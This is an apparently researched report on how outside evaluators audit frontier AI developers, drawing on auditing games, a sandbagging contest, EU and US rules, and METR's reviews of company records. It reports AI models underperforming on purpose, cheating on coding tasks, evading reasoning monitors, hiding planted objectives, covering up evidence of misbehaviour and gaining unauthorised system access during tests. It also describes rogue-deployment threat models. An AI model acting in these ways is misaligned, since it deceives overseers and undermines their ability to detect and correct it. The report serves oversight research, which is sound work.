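More recent games have mostly used AI agents as auditors, which lets researchers compare tools over many runs. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and won if any of its ten guesses was right.

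The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model continued as raw text, outside its usual chat format. White-box tools were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confession.

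Tools sometimes made the agent perform worse by giving it false leads. One white-box tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have. The agent's success rate with this tool dropped to 22.3%. In other cases the agent had good evidence but misinterpreted it. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help using their tools.

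None of these agents could search the training data, so the experiment approximates a group that the hidden-objective game lacked, one with access to the model's internals but not its training data. The agents benefited only slightly from the internals, which suggests that access to training data explains much of the auditors' success in the original game. This is only tentative evidence, because the two experiments used different models, tools and auditors.

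Extra access can help an auditor find one fault but make another harder to find. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases planted in models that handle clinical questions. All three white-box tools it tried helped it uncover racial bias, but altering the activations lowered the recovery score for age bias by 0.21.

Models that underperform on purpose, or sandbag, are harder to audit, and being able to train them clearly helps. Taylor and colleagues ran a sandbagging contest in which the blue team had five models, two of which were underperforming. The team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes on the activations. It classified one model correctly, suspected all three harmless models, and named one of the two underperformers as the only model fit to deploy. The probes had given better evidence than the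 transcripts, but the team wasn't confident enough in them to rely on them.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training an underperforming model on a single correct answer to a test question brought out its full ability, and the team caught the underperformer it had recommended for deployment. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Some harmless models also improved after one example, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The team ran out of time before trying the method on every task, and later analysis suggested that the method would have exposed the other underperformer.

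This comparison is cleaner than the one in the hidden-objective game because the same people examined the same models with and without the extra access. But in the second phase they could draw on their earlier work, and one team and a few models are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. An auditor who suspects sandbagging should probably fine-tune the model first to see what it can do, and treat intent as a separate question.

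Other methods of detecting deliberate underperformance also depend on the auditor's access. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes work by Tice and colleagues, who add random noise to a model's weights. The noise can disrupt the underperformance while leaving much of the model's ability intact, but only someone with the weights can add it. Reading the chain of thought requires less access, but Li and colleagues found that leading models could underperform without alerting a monitor of their reasoning in 16–36% of cases.

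### What the experiments leave unmeasured

Few kinds of contextual information other than training data have been tested in controlled experiments. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) came closest in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, where they gave an AI auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to use when setting up tests. Without these, the auditor has to invent a workplace, and the model being audited may notice that the workplace is fake and behave better than usual.

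A second AI model compared each test with a record of real use and tried to pick out the real one. It mistook the test for real use 4.6% of the time when the test was built without the deployment material and 32.8% of the time when it was built with it. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The material helped much less in a scenario where the audited model could prevent its own shutdown, since the situation itself looked like a test. The audited model cheated on its coding tasks about as often in the more realistic tests as in the less realistic ones. Kissane and colleagues caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

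Two other games suggest that background knowledge matters, though neither was designed to measure its effect. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but didn't train them to hide it. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, reviewed about 2,100 test conversations per model with an AI agent's help. Within two hours he had correctly separated the three saboteurs from two harmless models, while the agent's summary had flagged only one.

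He managed this without examining the models' internals. But the sabotage appeared mainly in work for Anthropic, and Treutlein and colleagues expected the saboteurs to be hard to distinguish without examples of such work. An Anthropic employee knows what that work looks like, whereas an outside evaluator would have to ask.

In the sandbagging contest, the rules barred the blue team from working out which models the red team had started from. With that information, the team could have compared scores before and after the extra training. The organisers considered it too helpful to allow, but any developer would have it on file.

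None of these experiments tested whether auditors do better with a developer's internal test reports, incident logs or minutes, or with the chance to interview staff. Goyal and colleagues say their framework could extend to documentation, deployment logs and the length of an audit. An experiment on internal records would be difficult to do well, because a planted fault has no history in the company. No engineer noticed it months earlier, and no manager decided to release the model anyway. The researchers would have to invent those records, and the auditors' success would depend largely on how much the researchers put in them. For now, the evidence on what records and interviews add comes from real audits, where nobody knows how much the auditor missed.

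## The EU Code of Practice and proposed scales of disclosure

In the experiments, researchers decided what the auditors could see, but in a real audit the developer mostly decides, within any limits the law sets. Some of the most detailed rules are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and the Code gives them one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show compliance by other means, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The experts who led the work on the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

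### What the Code requires

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives outsiders a role both before and after a model's release. Before release, qualified independent evaluators must assess the model for systemic risks, which include help with chemical weapons. According to the institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer can do without outside evaluators if the model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if the developer made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

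The developer judges whether a new model is comparably safe to an old one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the risk in question. A capable model could also score low by refusing chemistry questions or failing them on purpose. The Code requires developers to run these benchmarks in ways that minimise the risk of deliberate underperformance, but no outside evaluator has to confirm that they did.

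When a developer brings in outside evaluators, it must give them "adequate" access to the model. This may include activations, gradients, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, the developer must also provide the system prompt, training data, test sets, past results and the model specification (a document on how the model should behave), but only where these are appropriate to the risk and the type of test. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, though evaluators have often had much less, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But during a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the evaluators saw.

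After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators, can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. But this part of the Code doesn't entitle the evaluators to any internal records. In the chemistry test, they could find out whether refusals or filters explained the failure, but they would have no right to see what the developer removed from the training data.

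The Code also requires little outside scrutiny of the company itself. Each signatory must write a safety framework setting out how it will assess and reduce the risks of its models. It must check at least once a year whether it is following the framework, but it can do this check itself. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that the Code requires companies to assign responsibility for such assurance and report the results to the board, but lets them decide who does the work.

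The Commission's AI Office receives more information than the evaluators are guaranteed. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the office a report covering the model's training method and data, its internal uses, why the signatory considers the risks acceptable, and how it decided to proceed.

### The Commission's power to look for itself

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to supply documents and other information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if that information isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Those experts could get access that the developer had refused to a private evaluator.

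The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. For models that were already on the market when the duties took effect in August 2025, it has to wait until August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 is mainly useful for examining the model and its code. To get records, the Commission has to request them under Article 91, and it has to know what to ask for. The developer's report on the model should help, since an official who reads in it how the company decided to proceed can ask for the minutes of that decision.

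### Three levels of access

The Code describes three standards that an "appropriate" measure might meet. Best practice is what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce a risk. The state of the art goes beyond that, and "more innovative" methods go further still. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, information about it, and time. They first sort the information into four types and three degrees of disclosure, condensed here. "Dual-use" material has both legitimate and harmful uses.

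| Type of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics and websites; dual-use topics included; model specification; subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Share of the data that is dual-use; estimates of how much dual-use data got past the filters | Full breakdown by category; how the developer chose, filtered and generated data; controlled searches of the data |
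| Deployment configuration | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data connections; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent, including how it filters outside sources |
| Internal evaluations | Assertions about the results, such as a yes or no on whether they conflict with the evaluator's | Methods, frequency, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports; transcripts of attempts to break the model; tests of the safeguards |
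| Safety mitigations | List of safeguards; types of incident tracked; known vulnerabilities | Error rates and thresholds of filters; design of filters and refusal rules | Direct access to filters; safety training data, including hostile prompts; rules on employee access |

AL1 gives the evaluator black-box access, including old checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and the ability to switch filters off. The developer also supplies most of the minimal information in the table and details of how its filters work. Suppose the helpful-only model still fails the chemistry test with the filters off. The evaluator can then largely rule out refusals and filters as the cause, and the list of excluded topics may show that the developer tried to remove the relevant chemistry. But the evaluator doesn't know how much of it remained, and can't check the developer's assurance that its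 own results agree with the evaluator's. The evaluator could fairly report that it failed to get dangerous answers with the methods it tried, but the model might still know the chemistry and need better prompting, or be failing on purpose.

AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities of output words, control over sampling, the filters' responses, and a description of the developer's test methods. The evaluator can train the model on a few correct answers. If the score stays low, weak prompting and deliberate underperformance become less likely explanations, and the description may show whether the developer's testers used better prompts or tools. The evaluator could then conclude that the model probably lacks the knowledge, and that a user with modest fine-tuning would be unlikely to get it from the model. If the score jumps, the first test underestimated the model,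 though the sandbagging contest showed that a jump doesn't prove the model underperformed on purpose.

AL3 adds full white-box access, the developer's complete reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and more than 20 business days. An evaluator might find that the developer had removed the chemistry from the training data, that its own testers had failed with stronger prompts, and that the activations showed no sign of hidden knowledge. The evaluator could then explain why the model failed and would have some basis for predicting whether the result would hold for the next model, which the developer might train on differently filtered data. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

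The levels are less orderly than their descriptions suggest. AL2 is supposed to come with "substantial" information, but it requires no more about training data than AL1 does, because Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had disclosed more. The table's "substantial" column includes an estimate of how much dual-use material got past the filters, which would be especially useful in the chemistry test, but none of the three access levels lists it by name.

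Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the Code and suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. The Code's opening recital sets a higher standard, under which appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method. If AL2 is the state of the art, a major new model would usually need it. That seems reasonable, since Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now without significant security risks.

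Defining "appropriate" by current practice is a weak standard, because if no developer shows evaluators its training data, each can say that withholding it is normal. The Code partly avoids this problem by naming gradients and activations as examples of access that evaluators may need, even though few if any evaluators had received them from closed developers when the Code was published.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer worried about trade secrets could offer deeper access to the model instead of documents, but they warn that one kind of access can't fully replace another. Even with the full training dataset, an evaluator who can only query the model would struggle to find a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input). Extra documents are also of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them.

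### Company records and how far to trust them

Even the comprehensive column leaves out much of what an auditor of the company would want. For incidents, it includes only a list of the types tracked, and it doesn't cover who decided to release the model or what they knew. These omissions are understandable because Charnock and colleagues were writing about tests for dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues, who consider whole companies, add records of how a company allocates its computing power, governance records such as decision logs and meeting notes, and interviews with staff.

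Computing records are useful to safety auditors because they are harder to alter afterwards than a written report. If a developer says it thoroughly tested the helpful-only model for chemical weapons risks, its records should show computing time spent on those tests. A large training run that the developer didn't mention might mean there is another model to examine.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve rather than what access the evaluator received. AAL-1 matches current best practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier developers generally. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the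 company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

An evaluation can rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, an evaluator might have all the access in AL3 but receive internal test reports that someone had edited. Its findings would deserve little confidence unless it could compare the reports with the original logs or question the people who ran the tests.

Some of these records are very sensitive, so Brundage and colleagues suggest showing those to only a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor would then need a way to check that the summary hadn't left out information unfavourable to the developer.

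Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort information by what it reveals about a company. Their four categories could apply to the chemistry test as follows:

- Structural information covers how the company means to govern itself, for example an organisation chart that shows who must approve a release.
- Procedural information covers how it puts its policies into practice, for example the internal report on the chemistry results.
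- Operational information covers what actually happens, for example a tester's account of how the team ran the test.
- Technical information covers the models and infrastructure, for example the filter's code or the monitoring system.

Their "minimalist" review uses only structural sources. The more ambitious version adds procedural sources and staff interviews, and the comprehensive version uses all four. A minimalist review would cost little and carry little risk of leaks, but it could show only that the company had sensible plans. Interviews seem the most valuable addition for the effort. Homewood and colleagues point out that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior management, though some may censor themselves, especially if a manager or company lawyer is listening.

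Opening more records to reviewers carries some risk. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But that figure covers many kinds of outside firms and doesn't show how often reviewers were responsible.

Gomez and colleagues, who apply the same four categories to internal audit, expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest and findings about who makes decisions to last longer. A yearly audit may therefore be adequate for governance but much too infrequent for a chemistry filter that the developer adjusts every month.

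### US laws and the FRONTIER Act

Recent US rules concentrate on whether companies keep their own promises, rather than on outside tests of models as the EU Code does. The table compares two state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with separate requirements for large and very large developers.

| Rule | Status | Outside check | What the auditor may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | Only what the developer publishes or volunteers |
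| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; in force from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | All necessary materials, under the developer's security and confidentiality rules |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill introduced July 2026 | Yearly audit of compliance | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Same bill | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation, with reports at least every six months | The same, in unredacted form |

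California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how much they used outside evaluators when they release a new model. It doesn't give those evaluators a right to see anything. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped in later negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

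Illinois kept most of California's definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and added the audit. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). These amounts may not worry companies with billions in revenue.

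The Illinois audit could give auditors access to more company records than the EU Code does, since an auditor can't tell whether a company followed its framework without seeing what it did. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must get all necessary materials. But the framework also limits the audit. If a company commits to a chemistry test before each release in its framework, the auditor can check that the test took place and that the right people read the results, but doesn't have to judge whether the test was any good. A developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with specific commitments.

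The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) deals with this problem for the biggest companies. It defines a "very large" developer as one that has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years. Such a developer would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its framework, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally. That organisation could reject the chemistry test itself as too weak.

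The two parts of the bill also treat secrecy differently. For the yearly compliance audit, a developer could require on-site review and restrict note-taking and copying, which would make it hard for an auditor to compare hundreds of chemistry transcripts, for example. Limits on the licensed organisations would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and their reports would have to describe any material restriction on scope, access or information. Readers could then tell whether an organisation found no problem in the training data or never saw it. The bill doesn't explicitly require compliance auditors to report such restrictions, though they would have to describe the nature of the information they reviewed.

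The bill has sponsors from both parties but is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Unless Congress acts sooner, auditors of frontier developers in the United States will depend on voluntary access to internal records until the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

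## METR's 2026 reviews of internal records at AI companies

Evaluators have to negotiate access where no law gives it to them. METR, a non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe, has negotiated access with the largest developers several times. In 2025 it relied mainly on its own tests and a company's written assurances. By autumn 2026 it was reading internal documents that the public could see only in part.

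### OpenAI's written assurances

METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, before OpenAI released it. METR couldn't learn everything it wanted to know by testing the model, so it had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

METR took the same approach later that year with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. Its report paired the assumptions behind METR's risk assessment with summaries of OpenAI's assertions. One assumption was that OpenAI's training hadn't given the model a reason to hide relevant information or otherwise distort METR's results. OpenAI replied, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.

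Such an answer has some value because a specific written statement gives employees who know better something definite to object to. The question may also prompt someone at the company to check a fact nobody had checked. METR also had its own evidence from using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. Since the cheating was so open, the model probably hasn't learned to keep signs of misbehavior out of its reasoning.

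But a person who gives an assurance may not know the truth. Many teams work on a large model, and one of them may do something the others never hear about. For example, the commentator Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the topics of Anthropic's August 2026 report, one of which is that the company had exposed models' chains of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot". Grading the reasoning can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful to an evaluator looking for sandbagging. An employee who hadn't heard about the grading could honestly tell an evaluator that there was none.

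Readers of the GPT-5 report had even less information than METR did. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that the published version left out the checklist's specific language, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that the omissions didn't affect METR's conclusions. But readers who see only a summary of the checklist can't tell which question the developer answered. For example, "not artificially suppressed" might or might not describe a model whose developer removed chemistry from the training data.

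### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR moved from reviewing single models to reviewing whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information, partly through a questionnaire, about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which non-public facts to disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four companies.

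METR sorted its evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against a company's efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

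The conclusion about opportunity depended on information about the companies, because the same model could pose quite different risks at two companies. An evaluator can check on a test machine whether a model is able to start copies of itself. Whether it could do this at Google without being caught and stopped depends on the permissions Google gives its agents, whether a monitor checks what they do, and whether anyone responds to an alert.

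METR had evidence about Anthropic's monitoring beyond the company's own description. A METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 and tried to get past some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. An Anthropic employee had initiated this work separately from the pilot. The tester found several weaknesses that nobody had known about. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, but note that it was limited to very few people, a short time and a narrow range of the company's activity. METR had no comparable test of monitoring at the other three companies.

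METR's forecast also drew on what the companies told it. They could describe trends in the pace of their internal progress, which a test of one model at one time doesn't show. Outsiders can make a rougher forecast from public benchmarks, but these don't include unreleased models.

It is hard to tell how much each conclusion depends on private information, because METR combined that information with its own tests, the companies' published documents and outside research. Most of the private information came from the companies, so METR still had to rely on their word, but the pilot let METR compare what they said with how their internal models behaved.

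### Publication terms and good relations

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. METR considers this a clear improvement on earlier agreements, some of which required it to submit reports for approval.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could withdraw without the public being told, until it approved the use of its information. Four companies finished the pilot, but readers can't tell whether any others started it and withdrew. If companies with something to hide are more likely to leave, the remaining ones will look better than the industry as a whole.

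METR acknowledges these limits and says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Because its work depends on good relations with companies, it challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal in careful work. The lack of comparisons seems a greater loss, because a company with poor monitoring may face less pressure to improve if its weakness appears only in a general finding about four companies.

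METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest. But a company that dislikes a review can choose not to invite METR back, and METR would then lose the access that makes its reviews useful.

Holding private reports on four competitors also makes an evaluator a more attractive target for thieves. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

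The better publication terms didn't apply to all of METR's later work. In June, for an evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to the pilot's questionnaire. Because the answers were sensitive, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published.

### The survey behind Anthropic's February report

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose a particular level of risk and sets out the evidence. METR has reviewed several of these reports. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the text it had redacted from the public version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. For a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, METR again read an unredacted version, along with other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence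 generally well presented, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

METR was more critical of the next report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the summary of this survey had counted a missing response as a negative one. One response can matter in a small survey, and someone who read only the summary would probably not have noticed the mistake.

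METR also objected to the survey itself because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing may have influenced the replies. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably, and so increase the danger, well before automating it completely.

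METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons from Anthropic's. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic planned corrections, and METR updated its review to cover them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

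In this case, contextual information weakened Anthropic's argument, but tests of the model supported the company's conclusion. An evaluator with only the tests would have reached the right answer about Opus 4.6 but learned nothing about how well Anthropic assesses risk. The quality of those assessments matters for the next model because its test results may be less reassuring.

### What METR read of the August report

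Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk since the previous report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, though it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

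Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. If a model did try to do serious harm, Anthropic expects monitoring and other safeguards to limit the damage in most cases.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could read passages that the public couldn't, but did not have the records behind those passages. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced wider access for independent evaluators.

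Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

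The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since they could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid the monitoring. But readers of the public report would not have known that the redactions made the monitoring look stronger if METR had not told them. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove any part of it, and did neither.

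The weaker monitoring didn't change the reviewers' overall judgment, because that judgment rested mostly on the models' limited abilities. The weakness will matter more as the models improve, because if a later model could cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's case would depend on the two layers that METR trusted least.

METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Besides the private version of the report, Anthropic shared extensive other non-public data as part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives,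 so a company can be right that its current risk is low and still be late to notice that the risk is rising.

### How to tell whether records are complete

Even an unredacted report contains only what its authors knew and chose to include. Anthropic's search for its own security incidents shows that an apparently sincere effort can miss something.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had built the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, all those in which it believed Claude could have had internet access.

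In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found another set with internet access that the company's earlier search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

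Anthropic's own investigation had missed some transcripts, which its staff found when the need to give METR a full set made them look again. An evaluator who had asked only for the transcripts behind the three disclosed incidents would have received everything they requested without learning about the fourth incident.

The wider search found all four known incidents, but this is only slightly reassuring. A search that misses a third of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in five, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20. The four were also alike, because they all came from tests built by the same partner, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds. In the second stage, Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

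An evaluator could measure the miss rate more directly by planting harmless, realistic records of fake incidents in the logs before the search. A search that misses one incident in ten would find all of 30 planted records only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Finding all 30 would therefore be fairly good evidence that the search misses less than a tenth of incidents like the planted ones. The evaluator would need the company's permission, and the person running the search must not know which records are fake.

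Planted records don't help if the logging system never recorded an event, or if someone deleted the log. AI agents can also cause such gaps. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and said companies should protect the tools that record agents' activity as carefully as their other critical security systems. An evaluator should ask which people or systems can alter a log. Comparing records from different people or systems also helps. If computing records show that a large group of agents ran for six hours but the activity log covers only four, the log is missing two hours of activity.

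Evaluators can also check the records by asking people, especially those who didn't compile them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that developers give reasons whenever they refuse a request. An evaluator with this access can search for records that the company didn't think to offer, and a list of refusals at least shows where the gaps in access are.

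Anthropic also tried this internally for the August report, giving a copy of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and having it review the misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer can read far more of a company's messages than a small human team can, and might well notice an incident the assessment had left out. But Mythos 5 was one of the main models under assessment, so if it were misaligned in the way the report describes as unlikely, its review would be among the least trustworthy evidence.

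### What readers can check

Readers of these reviews must take more on trust than METR does, because they rely on METR's interpretation of the company's records as well as the records themselves. The terms of publication affect how much readers can check.

| METR's work | Non-public material | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, assessed February–March 2026 | Internal models, raw chains of thought and information from four companies | Could redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently; could not block the report |
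| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | A version without the usual safeguards, raw chain of thought, questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part; did neither |
| Automated research review and wider assessment, November 2026 | Private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say so and say whether its findings depended on it |

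METR had the most access for its wider assessment, published in November, but that report also had the most evidence redacted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

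Readers can check part of the estimate against the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public scale that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's recent gains on it have been about twice as fast as before, but the index can't show why. Faster progress could come from AI doing more of the research, more computing power, or better ideas by human staff, and most of the evidence that would separate these causes is inside the company.

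METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see which parts of the argument they have to take on trust. But METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the information it had agreed to withhold. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This is a serious problem because even a reader who is sure that METR is honest might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

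In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on hard scientific questions rather than rely on the evaluators' judgment. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, thinks the investigation came fairly close to this standard, although METR published its methods without the prompts or code. Publishing evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, and makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

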